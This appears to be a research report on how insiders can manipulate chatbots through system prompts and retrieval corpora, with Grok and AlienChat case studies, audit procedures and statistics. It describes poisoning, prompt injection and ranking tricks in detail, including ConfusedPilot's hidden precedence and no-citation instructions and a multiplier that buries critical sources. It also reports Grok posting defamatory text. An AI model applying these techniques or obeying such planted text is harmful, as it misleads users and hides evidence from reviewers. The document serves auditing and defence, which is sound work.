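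xAI said it had removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. It also seems to have withdrawn the line about politically incorrect claims. AI Central's *How Grok was Freed*, a blog post, reproduces a GitHub change that deletes it, though the blogger was not sure that the change was genuine.

If xAI's account is accurate, the July replies were an accident. They still matter for assessing insider risk, because the old instructions reached Grok by a route that the published record did not cover, and a dishonest employee could use the same route.

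### Grok's persona prompts

Reports in August 2025 described exposed prompts that Grok's operator had written for the chatbot's personas as part of its product. Lin and colleagues describe one persona as a "crazy conspiracist" who believes a secret global cabal controls the world. They treat the prompts as evidence that developers sometimes deliberately put engagement ahead of users' safety.

How far such a persona works against users depends on what they know about it. Someone who selects a character labelled as a conspiracy theorist has some warning, unlike someone who meets the same character under a neutral name. The exposed text shows what xAI instructed the model to do, but not how many people talked to the persona or whether it changed their beliefs.

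### Profile text on X, August 2026

In August 2026, outsiders manipulated Grok without access to its system prompt. X users wrote offensive statements in their profiles and asked Grok to repeat the profile text word for word. Grok then posted a baseless criminal accusation against Musk and a call for his assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* reports that the posts soon disappeared, that some accounts were banned and that xAI issued no formal statement. The phrase "prompt-injection glitch" came from Grok, so it is weak evidence of the cause.

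The technique only loosely fits IBTimes UK's description of it as a classic indirect injection, because the profiles supplied the statements but the instruction to repeat them came from the user's own message.

In May 2025 the altered system prompt applied to every conversation, so people who asked about a dog or a baseball player got replies about South Africa. The profile trick in August 2026 needed a new request for each bad reply, and anyone could open the profile to see where the words came from. Nobody had changed the system prompt in that case, so restoring it or requiring a second approver for prompt edits would not have stopped the users.

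### The AlienChat prosecution in Shanghai

Courts have examined one case in which operators rewrote a system prompt. AlienChat, a Chinese companion app launched in 2023, let people chat with characters that they or other users had created. Its two developers built it on language models from outside China. A Shanghai district court found that they had written and modified system prompts to get past the models' ethical limits so that the app could keep producing obscene content. In September 2025, the court convicted both of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months.

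The case began with complaints from users, and police arrested the developers in April 2024. According to El País' *China abre la vía judicial para castigar a los creadores* (2026), some users said that the app itself often steered conversations towards explicit sexual descriptions, which could include violence or domination.

By then AlienChat had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom paid, and had collected 3.63 million yuan in membership fees. Police sampled 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classified 3,618 (29%) as obscene. Those 3,618 chats came from 141 of the 150 users.

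These figures show that the content was common among paying users, but the defence disputed its cause. In South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026), the lawyer Zhou Xiaoyang accepts that his client edited the prompt, but says the purpose was to make the model more intelligent and better at meeting users' emotional needs. He also argues that users led the conversations and, citing technical experts, that the foreign models were prone to sexual replies anyway. Running the same models on the same messages, with and without the developers' prompt, would show how much the prompt added.

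The trial court was not persuaded and held that the app's output was highly controllable and predictable and that the developers had real control over it, according to etnet's *內地首宗AI陪聊App涉黃案二審未宣判* (2026). The developers also had influence beyond the prompt, because AlienChat ranked popular characters and rewarded the users who created them.

The appeal court adjourned in January 2026 over the technical questions and held a second hearing in May. On December 3, 2026, it left both sentences unchanged but widened the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material, according to a defendant's family, whose account 刘 (2026) reported for the Beijing News in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*. Zhou described the same outcome to 扬子晚报 in *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026). The wider charge is notable because the trial court had accepted that private chats with a model were not dissemination in the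 typical sense.

Lin and colleagues conclude from the trial ruling that legal responsibility falls on whoever controls the system prompt. That seems too broad, because the court was applying Chinese obscenity law and also weighed the amount of material, the number of members and the fees. The case is strong evidence that an operator can use a system prompt to defeat restrictions that a model developer built in. It is more mixed evidence of an operator turning a chatbot against its users, because some users complained about the content and others may have been paying for it.

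### Control over what the chatbot looks up

None of these cases involves an insider altering the documents a chatbot retrieves. The February instruction comes closest, because it controlled the use of search results, but it was part of the system prompt.

A fault in Grok 4 shows another way an owner's words can influence a chatbot's answers. In July 2025 xAI explained that when a user asked the model what it thought, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the topic, to align itself with the company (quoted in Willison, 2025). xAI also explained that when asked its surname, the model had searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI changed the prompt to require answers based on independent analysis. Until then, Musk could have shifted Grok's stated opinion on a subject by posting about it, without changing the prompt or any setting. xAI treated the behaviour as a mistake,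 and its explanation does not suggest that Musk used it deliberately.

An operator that published its own encyclopaedia and used it as a source for its chatbot would have more direct control. It could rewrite an article, and the chatbot would then cite the article as though it were an outside authority. To prove manipulation, an investigator would need dated versions of the article, a record of the passages retrieved for particular questions, and answers generated without the article. The public might be able to get the dated versions, but the operator would hold the retrieval records, if anyone had kept them. We can't infer from the Grok and AlienChat cases how often this kind of manipulation happens, because none of them depended on the contents of a corpus.

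### Which cases become known

A manipulation becomes a public case only if someone notices it and can show it to others. Grok's replies about South Africa were public and plainly off topic. In February, a user was able to read Grok's system prompt. AlienChat's users went to the authorities, who could then examine stored conversations.

An investigator would have none of these advantages with Calder's line discouraging appeals. The conversation is private, the answer stays on the subject, and a member who never hears about the deadline has no reason to complain about the chatbot.

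The known cases can't be used to estimate how common insider manipulation is or to describe a typical example. Suppose insiders carry out 100 manipulations, of which 10 are blatant and 90 subtle, and outsiders discover half of the blatant ones and 1% of the subtle ones. On average, they will find five blatant cases and about one subtle case. Roughly 85% of the known cases will be blatant, although 90% of all the manipulations were subtle. These numbers are invented, but blatant cases will be overrepresented whenever they are much easier to find.

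Reading prompts directly avoids some of this bias because researchers don't have to wait for a scandal. Lin and colleagues reviewed the system prompts of 88 commercial products and found that roughly 40% contained at least one instruction that worked against users' interests. Many of these instructions may be careless rather than malicious. Auditors can also review only the prompts they can obtain, so audits, like news coverage, miss operators that keep their prompts secret.

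The known cases may also overstate the role of rogue employees. xAI twice attributed a change to someone acting without approval. Both accounts may be true, but an operator that had ordered such a change itself would have good reason to give the same explanation, and it would also hold the edit log.

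## Checking how the system prompt can steer answers

A system prompt can change an answer without containing a command. It may include an example to copy or a rule about which documents to trust. A reviewer who searches Calder's prompt only for suspicious commands will miss lines like these.

### Six kinds of steering

A direct instruction specifies what the reply should contain, such as a recommendation of Calder's most expensive plan. The member can see the recommendation but can't tell whether it came from the prompt or from the facts of her case.

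A line in the system prompt can also shift the standard by which the model judges a case. Suppose members ask about 100 treatments that their plans cover and 100 that their plans exclude, and the assistant answers "probably covered" for 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. An insider adds a line asking for caution about promising coverage, and the figures fall to 60 and 8. Under the usual statistical model of such decisions, the assistant still distinguishes the two groups as well as before, but it now needs stronger evidence to answer "probably covered". As a result, it tells 20 more members that a covered treatment probably isn't covered. Overall accuracy drops only from 80% to 76%, so a test that reports only accuracy could easily miss the change.

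Psychologists call the willingness to say yes "response bias" and the ability to tell cases apart "discriminability". *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that system prompts mainly affect response bias when models make safety decisions. Decisions about insurance cover may or may not follow the same pattern.

Many system prompts include worked examples, which pair a question with a good answer for the model to imitate. If every borderline example ends in a refusal, the model may start refusing borderline cases even without an instruction to do so. Some examples also show the reasoning behind the answer. In an insurance chatbot, an example that subtracts the deductible twice could lead the model to repeat the mistake in its calculations for members.

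Several research groups have attacked models this way. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes BadChain, which hid triggers in worked examples to redirect a model's reasoning, and SABER, which did the same for code generation. It notes that such attacks work only if the attacker can intercept the user's input, control the system prompt or insert examples while the model is in use. An outsider would struggle to get this access, but Calder's product manager has it as part of the job.

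Rules about sources change which evidence the chatbot uses, as the February 2025 line in Grok's prompt did. At Calder, a line could tell the chatbot to rank the hospital network's leaflets above the plan booklets. Finally, an instruction to omit or hide something can make a reply misleading even if every sentence in it is true.

The table gives a judgement of how visible each kind of steering is to someone who sees only replies.

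| Kind of steering | In a single reply | Across many replies |
|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | The content is visible, its origin isn't | The same advice goes to people with different needs |
| Shifted standard | Usually nothing, because each decision looks defensible | The share of yes and no answers moves |
| Misleading worked examples | Sometimes a copied phrase or format | Borderline cases lean one way |
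| Flawed sample reasoning | The wrong step, if the reply shows its working | The same error recurs |
| Rules about sources | The cited source, but not the ignored one | Some sources never appear |
| Omission or hiding | Nothing, unless the reader already knows the missing fact | The fact is missing even where it is relevant |

### Guo and Cai's experiments and a later extension

Guo and Cai tested whether poisoned system prompts would lower accuracy on tasks with checkable answers in mathematics, coding, logical reasoning and language processing. They used models from early 2025, including both ordinary generative models and reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The attack succeeded against both kinds without a jailbreak (a technique for getting a model to abandon its safety rules), which is unsurprising because getting a sum wrong doesn't break those rules.

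Asking the model to reason step by step, known as chain-of-thought prompting, normally improves accuracy on such tasks. Guo and Cai report that the poisoning still worked when they used this technique, and that it made both chain-of-thought prompting and retrieval notably less effective at raising accuracy. This is probably because the model reads the user's request, the retrieved passage and the poisoned prompt together. At Calder, the search might find the right plan booklet, but a line in the prompt could still lead the model to misapply it.

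Pham and Le (2026), in *PARASITE*, studied system prompts that look harmless but compromise the answers to chosen questions, such as whom to vote for as US president, and leave other answers almost unaffected. This would be less conspicuous than making the assistant worse at everything, which would soon attract complaints. In the paper's scenario, the attacker is an outsider who relies on operators to download the prompt from a public marketplace and install it, but an insider could install it directly.

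Their method searches for effective wording automatically and doesn't need access to the model's weights. On the targeted questions, it cut F1 (an accuracy score that penalises both wrong and missed answers) by up to 70%. The altered prompts also got past a filter that flags improbable text and another that corrects typing errors, because genuine system prompts are untidy too.

This supports Guo and Cai's general finding but doesn't replicate it. The attack is different, 70% is the largest reduction rather than a typical one, and the commercial models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are no newer than the models of early 2025. The result is more useful as a warning about testing, because Calder's assistant could score normally on a reviewer's general accuracy test even if its prompt misleads every member who asks about one treatment.

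### "Position is Power"

An operator can also change answers by describing the user to the model. In *Position is Power*, Neumann and colleagues compared the effects of putting a description of the user in the system prompt and putting it in the user's own message. They used 50 demographic descriptors in six categories: ethnicity, political opinion, religion or philosophy, trade union membership, health, and sex life and orientation. They tested six models released in 2024, a larger and a smaller one from each of three developers.

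In the first experiment, the model wrote 200 words about each group for each kind of user. A separate program scored how negative each description was. For each described group, the researchers subtracted the lowest score from the highest to measure how much the description depended on who was supposedly asking. They averaged this range over all groups, once with the user's identity in the system prompt and once with it in the user message, and subtracted the second average from the first. A positive result means that descriptions varied more when the identity was in the system prompt.

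| Developer | Smaller model | Difference | Larger model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o-mini | −0.003 | GPT-4o | 0.127 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.335 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.197 |

When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who preserve inequality and the exploitation of workers. When the user stated the same identity in their message, the description was neutral and close to the one it gave a nationalist.

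In the second experiment, the model ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 decisions about scarce resources, in areas such as healthcare, finance and disaster relief. The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. In an organ transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, B, C, D when the user was identified as Black in the user's message. When that information was in the system prompt instead, it ranked them A, C, B, D and replied in a stereotyped dialect. Only B and C changed places, which is one of the six pairs, so τ between the two rankings is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

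In every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, demographic information changed the rankings more when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, compared with rankings made without it. The pattern was less consistent when the text only hinted at identity through tastes, habits and values. In the larger models, these hints changed the rankings more when they were in the user's message.

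The two prompts differed in wording as well as position, a weakness that matters for the title's claim. In the system prompt, the researchers wrote "You are talking to" followed by the identity, and told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". The user's message contained only "I am" and the identity. Some of the slanted descriptions may therefore come from the added instruction rather than the position. Using identical wording in both places would separate the two effects.

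The error bars show variation between demographic groups, not statistical significance, so a difference as small as GPT-4o-mini's can't count as an effect in either direction. Calder's case would still resemble the tested one if the chat software took a member's age or diagnosis from her records and added it to the system prompt with advice on how to talk to such people. The answers she gets could then change because of a description she never gave and can't see.

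### The instruction hierarchy and a malicious operator

Training a model on the instruction hierarchy defends against outsiders, but it should also make the model obey a malicious operator more reliably when told to withhold something a user asks for.

*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) shows how such training can work. A second model rewrote half of the user prompts so that they conflicted with the system prompts. The model being trained earned its reward by working out how the two prompts related and giving the system prompt priority. This rule ranks instructions by their source, not by whose interests they serve.

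Operators can also add reminders of the hierarchy to the prompt. One set of reminders in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* tells the model to preserve higher-priority constraints even when the user asks it to disregard them. An honest operator might add these reminders to stop outsiders from overriding its rules. If Calder's prompt also contained the line that discourages appeals, the reminders would protect that line too.

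The argument assumes that models follow the hierarchy, but many do so unreliably. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of incompatible rules that a program can check, such as replying in French or in English. They put one rule in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. The share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 0.10 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.96 for the highest-scoring of the eight models.

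They also tested the models with both rules in the user's message, to measure the effect of placing one in the system prompt. Placing it there raised compliance with that rule by 0.45 in Gemma-4-31B and by 0.20 in gpt-oss-20b, but lowered it in two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B. Among the three Gemma-4 models, the gain increased with model size.

*IH-Benchmark* includes rules closer to what a business might want, such as bans on discussing a topic or mentioning competitors. In its 2026 results, 32 model configurations averaged 84.6% compliance when the system prompt conflicted with the user, but 69.6% when the user conflicted with text from a tool. Overall scores for individual configurations ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Zeng (2025) reports in *Who is In Charge?* that models often ignore the priority of the system prompt but strongly obey social cues such as authority or consensus.

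Reminders in the prompt don't reliably make a model follow the instruction hierarchy. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites earlier evidence that stating the hierarchy does little when instructions conflict. In Balp-Straffon and colleagues' tests, a system prompt that stressed its own authority raised compliance by 0.27 in gpt-oss-20b and had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Operators that run an open-weight model can also adjust its internal activations while it writes, which raised Llama's compliance on four of the conflicts from 0.132 to 0.530 in the researchers' tests.

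An operator can still manipulate a model that obeys the hierarchy poorly. All the low scores come from conflicts, in which the user asked for something the system prompt ruled out. When the user simply gave a task and the rule was in the system prompt, each of the eight models, including Llama-3.1-8B, followed the rule at least 94% of the time on average. Most insider manipulation would not cause such a conflict. For example, a member who doesn't know that she can appeal won't ask the assistant to ignore a line about appeals.

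Hierarchy training matters most when the member pushes back. If she asks directly for the appeal deadline, a model that favours users would probably give it, while a model that puts the system prompt first might withhold it. Insider manipulation is possible without this training, but the training can take away a remedy that users would otherwise have.

A reasonable reply to the argument is that the hierarchy also places the model developer above the operator. If the developer's rules forbid withholding a deadline that a user needs, better hierarchy training should make the model disobey Calder. Whether it does depends on what those rules cover and how well the model applies them. Tests of format, topic and competitor rules can't show what the model would do, because a model that always writes in French on request might still refuse to mislead a patient.

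### Testing the prompt line by line

A reviewer with access to Calder's prompt can measure what each line does by running the same questions with the line and without it. The steps are:

1. Take the complete request from the software's logs, since some of the governing text may sit outside the field labelled "system prompt".
2. Keep the model version, the settings, the conversation history and the retrieved passages fixed.
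3. For each line, choose questions that it could affect and some that it shouldn't.
4. Decide in advance which fact or recommendation to look for in the replies.
5. Run every question several times with the full prompt, then several times with only that line removed.

To test the appeals line, the reviewer could give the chatbot 20 questions from members with refused claims and count the replies that mention the deadline. Some questions should be about the deadline itself and others only about what to do next, because the line may affect replies to the second kind more.

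Suppose the reviewer first collects 10 replies with the line and 10 without it, and later collects 100 of each. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares that mention the deadline and n is the number of replies for each version, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is:

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

| Replies per version | Mention the deadline with the line | Mention it without the line | Difference | 95% interval |
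|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 20 points | −19 to 59 points |
| 100 | 62 | 81 | 19 points | 7 to 31 points |

The differences are almost the same size, but the first could easily be due to chance, while the second probably isn't. Smaller effects take far more replies to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 75%, the reviewer would need about 1,100 replies per version.

The 100 replies should include five for each of the 20 questions. A hundred replies to one question would measure the effect on that question precisely but provide little information about the others. Even with 20 questions, the interval applies only to those tested, so the questions should be chosen as carefully as the number of repeats.

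Testing every line also makes false alarms more likely. If the prompt has 12 harmless lines and each check has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 46%. The simplest remedy is to retest any suspicious line with new replies. A first pass needs only 1,300 replies, 100 for each of 13 versions of the prompt (the full one and 12 with one line missing).

Removing one line at a time can also hide an effect. If two lines both discourage appeals, the model may behave the same way when either is missing. xAI said the three instructions it blamed for Grok's replies in July 2025 had their effect together. It therefore helps to remove related lines as a group, and also to add each line alone to a minimal prompt. The reviewer can replace a long passage with neutral text of similar length, in case the model is reacting to the length of the prompt.

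Two controls from the research are worth copying. *IH-Benchmark* includes 365 scenarios with no conflicting instruction, which show whether a model can do the basic task at all. Calder's equivalent would be questions about opening hours or lost cards, whose answers should be the same with and without the appeals line. Moving a rule into the user's message, as Balp-Straffon and colleagues did, would show whether a line's effect comes from its content or its position.

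A reviewer with 1,300 replies to score may want another model to grade them, but *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that when system and user instructions conflicted, judge models tended to prefer the reply that followed the user and broke the system prompt. On examples from an earlier hierarchy benchmark, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A judge asked which reply is better could therefore misreport how often the assistant followed the system prompt. It is safer to give the grader only the question and the reply, ask whether the reply states the appeal deadline, and have a person check a sample of the grades.

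## Checking how the retrieval corpus can steer answers

A reviewer who tests the system prompt line by line has to hold the retrieved passages fixed. The same passages then appear in every run, so the test will miss tampering that changed which passages reach the model. The retrieval corpus and its settings therefore need a separate check.

Suppose a member asks Calder's assistant whether Northfield, an invented clinic, is a good place for her MRI. The corpus holds patient survey results, a safety inspection summary and leaflets from the hospital network that owns Northfield. The assistant could mislead her even if all these documents are accurate.

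### From document to citation

Someone first chooses which documents go into the corpus. An administrator who wants to protect Northfield can delete the inspection summary, add more leaflets, or leave an outdated leaflet in place. If waiting times have doubled since the network wrote its leaflet, the old text misleads members, and a reviewer has no edit to find.

Software then splits each document into passages, because the search ranks passages rather than whole documents. A split can separate a rule from its exception. If the rule that Calder pays for scans at Northfield is in one passage and the exception for weekend appointments is in the next, the search may find only the rule.

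An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same with the member's question. The search usually scores a passage by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction:

sim(q, d) = E(q) · E(d) / (‖E(q)‖ × ‖E(d)‖)

Here q is the question, d is the passage, E gives the vector and ‖ ‖ its length. A contributor can raise a passage's score by wording it like the questions members ask. *Bias Amplification in RAG* (2025) describes a more technical version, in which an attacker makes the model's answers more biased by crafting documents that exploit the embedding space. More simply, administrators can delay rebuilding the index. Until the software rebuilds it, the search may keep finding the old version of an article that an employee has already corrected.

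The remaining steps rank the passages, filter them, insert the best ones into the context and attach citations. The table lists what an insider could change at each step and where a reviewer might see the change.

| Step | What an insider could change | Where the change would show |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing documents | Add, delete or edit a document, or leave an outdated one in place | Edit history, except for text left in place |
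| Splitting | Separate a rule from its exception | The stored passages |
| Embedding | Reword text to resemble likely questions, or delay re-indexing | Edit history and the date of the index |
| Ranking | Raise or lower the scores of chosen sources | Retrieval settings, or original scores beside adjusted ones |
| Filtering | Restrict the search to some sources | Retrieval settings |
| Inserting | Shorten, reorder or relabel passages | The full request sent to the model |
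| Citing | Hide a source or give it a misleading title | The displayed reply, compared with the request |

### Five passages and one multiplier

The search finds five passages about Northfield, and the software gives the top three to the model. The favourable passages all come from the hospital network. An administrator adds a setting that multiplies the scores of the network's passages by 1.12.

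| Passage | Original score | Original rank | Adjusted score | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection summary (critical) | 0.82 | 1 | 0.820 | 4 |
| Network leaflet (favourable) | 0.79 | 2 | 0.885 | 1 |
| Patient survey (critical) | 0.77 | 3 | 0.770 | 5 |
| Network web page (favourable) | 0.75 | 4 | 0.840 | 2 |
| Network newsletter (favourable) | 0.74 | 5 | 0.829 | 3 |

Before the change, the model received two critical passages and one favourable one. It now receives three favourable ones, even though nobody has added a false sentence or edited a document.

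A smaller multiplier would still lift the web page above the survey, giving favourable passages two of the three places, as long as it exceeded 0.77/0.75 (about 1.027). Above 0.82/0.74 (about 1.108), the last critical passage drops out. An administrator could defend either figure as a modest preference for official sources.

If the software used all five passages instead of three, the multiplier would change only their order. But the larger number would itself turn a 2–1 majority of critical passages into a 3–2 majority of favourable ones.

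A standard retrieval test could miss the multiplier because such tests often measure recall, the share of relevant passages that the search returns. All five passages are relevant to the member's question, so recall is three out of five with or without the multiplier. To detect the effect, the reviewer has to count the passages on each side separately. With the multiplier, the number of critical passages returned falls from two out of two to none.

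### What an outsider has to achieve

An outsider can't change the multiplier. They have to get a document into the corpus, make it rank high enough to reach the model, and get the model to rely on it in its answer.

Adding text to what a chatbot retrieves is easiest when the chatbot searches the web. *When LLMs Learn to Lie*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how the computer scientist Mark Riedl put a message on his website asking Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel. Copilot then included this in its answers about him. Adding text to Calder's corpus is harder because someone at Calder decides what goes in.

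Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) studied the other two requirements in *PoisonedRAG*, where they call them the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The two can conflict, because a text that only repeats the member's question would rank very high but wouldn't give the model an answer. *PoisonedRAG* therefore builds each text from two parts, one to make it resemble the question and one to lead the model to the attacker's chosen answer.

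In the main setting, the attacker could not read the corpus or query the retriever or the model. Adding five texts per question to a corpus of 2,681,468 still made the model give the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the targeted questions. A large corpus therefore offers little protection, since the retriever discards nearly all of it before the model reads anything. The result is now dated, because the eight models tested included older models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2. The attacker also had to choose each question and its false answer in advance.

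*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) adds that PoisonedRAG works only when more of the retrieved texts are poisoned than correct. If Calder's software uses three passages, an outsider would need to poison at least two of them. An insider could write one false article and filter out the correct ones.

Some outsiders try to steer answers without changing the corpus. Microsoft reports many real attempts to plant lasting product recommendations in assistants' memory through links that fill in a prompt when a user clicks them. This is evidence that outsiders want to shape assistants' recommendations, but not that they have poisoned a company's document collection.

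A contributor such as the hospital network has already met the first requirement, because Calder invited it to add documents. An administrator also controls the ranking. The model still has to treat the text as reliable, but that is much easier to achieve when the text is true.

### True documents that favour one side

In *Epistemic Bias Injection*, Wu and Saxena (2025) tested whether an outsider could shift a chatbot's opinions with accurate passages. Their attacker can publish new text but can't see the corpus or alter the retriever, the ranking or any existing entry. The attacker first has a language model write eight passages with different views on a question. The attacker then uses the passages' embeddings to place them on a scale between opposing stances, selects the most extreme, and has the model write up to ten more that take the same side.

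The tests used 452 contested questions and a corpus of 4,662 Wikipedia pages, and the search retrieved five passages for each question. The share of relevant genuine passages that the search found fell by 15% to 98%, depending on how many passages the attacker added. The answers of all three models tested, including GPT-4.1, shifted toward the attacker's position, even though the models were prompted to think critically about what they read.

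Wu and Saxena ran an automated fact-checker, WikiCheck, on each sentence, and it didn't expose the added passages. Of the sentences it could judge, it supported 73% to 79% in the added passages, depending on which side they took, and 63% in the genuine Wikipedia text. WikiCheck is not very accurate, though, since it disputed more than a third of the genuine sentences it could judge.

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, measured the effect on more recent models. They took 210 questions on 42 controversial topics and added two to seven documents per topic, all arguing for the same side. Two people checked 252 of the 588 documents, and after review all 252 were judged to contain verifiable claims that their sources supported.

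A separate model then labelled each answer as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (−1), and the researchers averaged the labels to get a score. A score of +0.373 means that, among the answers counted, the share of supporting answers was 37.3 percentage points higher than the share of opposing ones. With no added documents, the score was +0.043. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.8.

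| Added documents as a share of those arguing about the topic | Score when they support | Score when they oppose |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

At the highest share, four models from other companies also moved towards the position of the added documents. Their scores ranged from +0.318 to +0.495 with supporting documents and from −0.095 to −0.424 with opposing ones. On average, fewer than two of the five passages Claude received were added ones. Slanting an opinion therefore seems to take fewer planted passages than making a model answer a factual question falsely, although some of the genuine passages may have leaned the same way.

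Yang and colleagues also tested a defence relevant to the Northfield example. They gave the model two supporting, two opposing and one neutral passage from the same search results, instead of the top five passages. When the share of supporting documents was highest, this cut the score from +0.373 to +0.153 with the same corpus and prompt. The choice of passages alone can therefore change answers, and an insider could just as easily use a selection rule to create a slant.

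Adding an instruction to weigh both sides brought the score down to +0.024. The instruction without the balanced selection reduced it only to +0.256, presumably because a model can't weigh evidence it hasn't received.

This defence suits an outsider's attack better than an insider's. An administrator could switch it off, or defeat it by deleting the critical documents, because the rule fills the empty places with the next-highest-ranked passages when the search finds no opposing ones. A fixed quota is also wrong for some questions. A plan booklet alone may settle whether Calder covers a scan, and if Northfield has a poor safety record, reserving two places for favourable passages makes it look safer than it is. Yang and colleagues tested only in English, with one retriever and documents written by language models.

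Other research considers attackers whose position is closer to an insider's. *Topic-FlipRAG* (2025) shifts a chatbot's stance across a group of related questions, and existing defences proved inadequate in its tests. According to Wu and Saxena, the attack edits documents already in the database. They regard the need for write access as a barrier, but a claims employee at Calder has that access to his own articles. Yao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CONTROLNET*, include an attacker who collects documents for the corpus and has elevated access to it. Their example is a customer-service chatbot that spreads advertisements.

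Wu and Saxena's own defence looks for passages that are both unusually relevant and unusually one-sided. They argue that an attacker would need precise knowledge of the genuine passages to avoid it. The defence therefore depends partly on the attacker lacking that knowledge, but Calder's administrator can get it by reading the passages.

### ConfusedPilot and the colleague's document

The insider who manipulates a workplace assistant may be an ordinary employee. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested Copilot for Microsoft 365, which answers employees' questions from the company's shared documents. In the paper's invented company, a saleswoman named Eve wants to mislead Bob, the sales director, about fleece jacket sales. She can save a document to the shared drive but has no control over Copilot or anyone else's files.

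Eve first saves a false sales report. This fails because Copilot presents both her figures and the genuine ones, with a link to each report, so Bob can see that they conflict.

She then adds a claim that her report takes precedence over all others. Copilot now gives Bob only the false figures, although it still cites her report. When she also adds a request not to cite the document, the link disappears and Bob has no source to check. Marking her report as confidential makes Copilot refuse to answer any questions on the subject, even though the genuine report is not confidential. This is indirect prompt injection, except that an insider wrote the instructions.

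Eve's report didn't work immediately. With 100 genuine documents on the subject and one false one, Copilot's answer changed after 74 seconds. With 500 genuine and 50 false, it took 406 seconds. Copilot also kept using a false report for about 42 seconds after its author deleted it, and for about 74 seconds if she removed the false text but kept the document.

That window is short, but the false figures can outlast it. If Bob copies Copilot's answer into a memo, Copilot may later retrieve the memo, which has his name on it. An investigator who looked only at current documents would then suspect Bob instead of Eve.

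RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured delays rather than success rates, so their work shows that the attack was possible but not how reliably it worked. It also dates from 2024, and a model better trained in the instruction hierarchy should give less weight to commands inside a document.

It is unclear whether Microsoft has fixed the problem. The paper reports no fix, and Microsoft does not appear to have announced one for ConfusedPilot. It has fixed other flaws in Copilot, including EchoLeak, which let an attacker steal company data by sending an email. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had fixed EchoLeak and that no customers were affected, although The Decoder reports that the full fix took five months. UC Today's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* reports that Microsoft has also fixed a later set of flaws called SearchLeak, but argues that the root cause remains.

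Both fixes concern leaks of confidential data, so one employee's document may still be able to suppress another's. A company that uses Copilot could check this by repeating the experiment in a test workspace, with harmless documents that contradict each other.

### Why citations help less against omission

Citations are useful when a document is false. If a cited help article wrongly excludes MRI scans, the member can open it and compare it with her plan booklet, and Calder can find out who wrote the article.

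Citations are much less useful in the Northfield example. The reply cites three genuine documents from the hospital network, and each supports the sentence attached to it. A careful member who opens all three will probably trust the answer more, because none of them mentions the inspection. As Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard Business School told Communications of the ACM, "You don't see anything beyond what the system shows you." An ordinary search engine at least lets the user scroll through further results.

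Automated scoring has the same weakness. Yang and colleagues note that RAGAS, a set of measures for evaluating retrieval systems, scores an answer's faithfulness by comparing it with the retrieved passages. An answer that faithfully repeats three favourable passages can therefore score well.

Calder can learn more from citations by looking at many of them together. Suppose the inspection summary has the highest original score for 200 questions about Northfield, but the assistant never cites it. Each reply might look reasonable, but the pattern would be hard to explain without a filter, a multiplier or some other rule against the document. Calder could also show members the titles of passages that ranked just below the cutoff, though an insider who controls the display could remove them.

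### Comparing answers with a wider or independent corpus

To find an omission, the reviewer needs a second set of documents that the suspected insider didn't select. With access to Calder's system, the check could go as follows:

1. Choose questions that the documents could influence. Include contested ones, such as which clinic to use, and settled ones, such as the size of a deductible.
2. Decide which facts a fair answer should mention.
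3. Collect answers from the assistant as it stands, and save the retrieved passages.
4. Repeat the questions with a wider search of the same corpus, using more passages and no multipliers or filters.
5. Repeat them with an independent corpus, built from original sources such as the inspector's own report and the signed plan terms.

The model, system prompt and question wording should stay the same throughout. The pattern of differences then suggests where to look.

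| Current answers and wider search | Wider search and independent corpus | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Differ | Agree | Multipliers, filters and the number of passages |
| Agree | Differ | Missing, altered or outdated documents |
| Differ | Differ | Both the settings and the documents |
| Agree | Agree | The system prompt or the model, if the answers still seem slanted |

Suppose the reviewer asks 40 questions about clinics, each with one known safety finding that a fair answer should mention. The current assistant mentions the finding in 11 answers, and the wider search mentions it in 31. Because both versions answered the same questions, the reviewer can pair the results:

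| | Wider search mentions it | Wider search omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Current assistant mentions it | 9 | 2 |
| Current assistant omits it | 22 | 7 |

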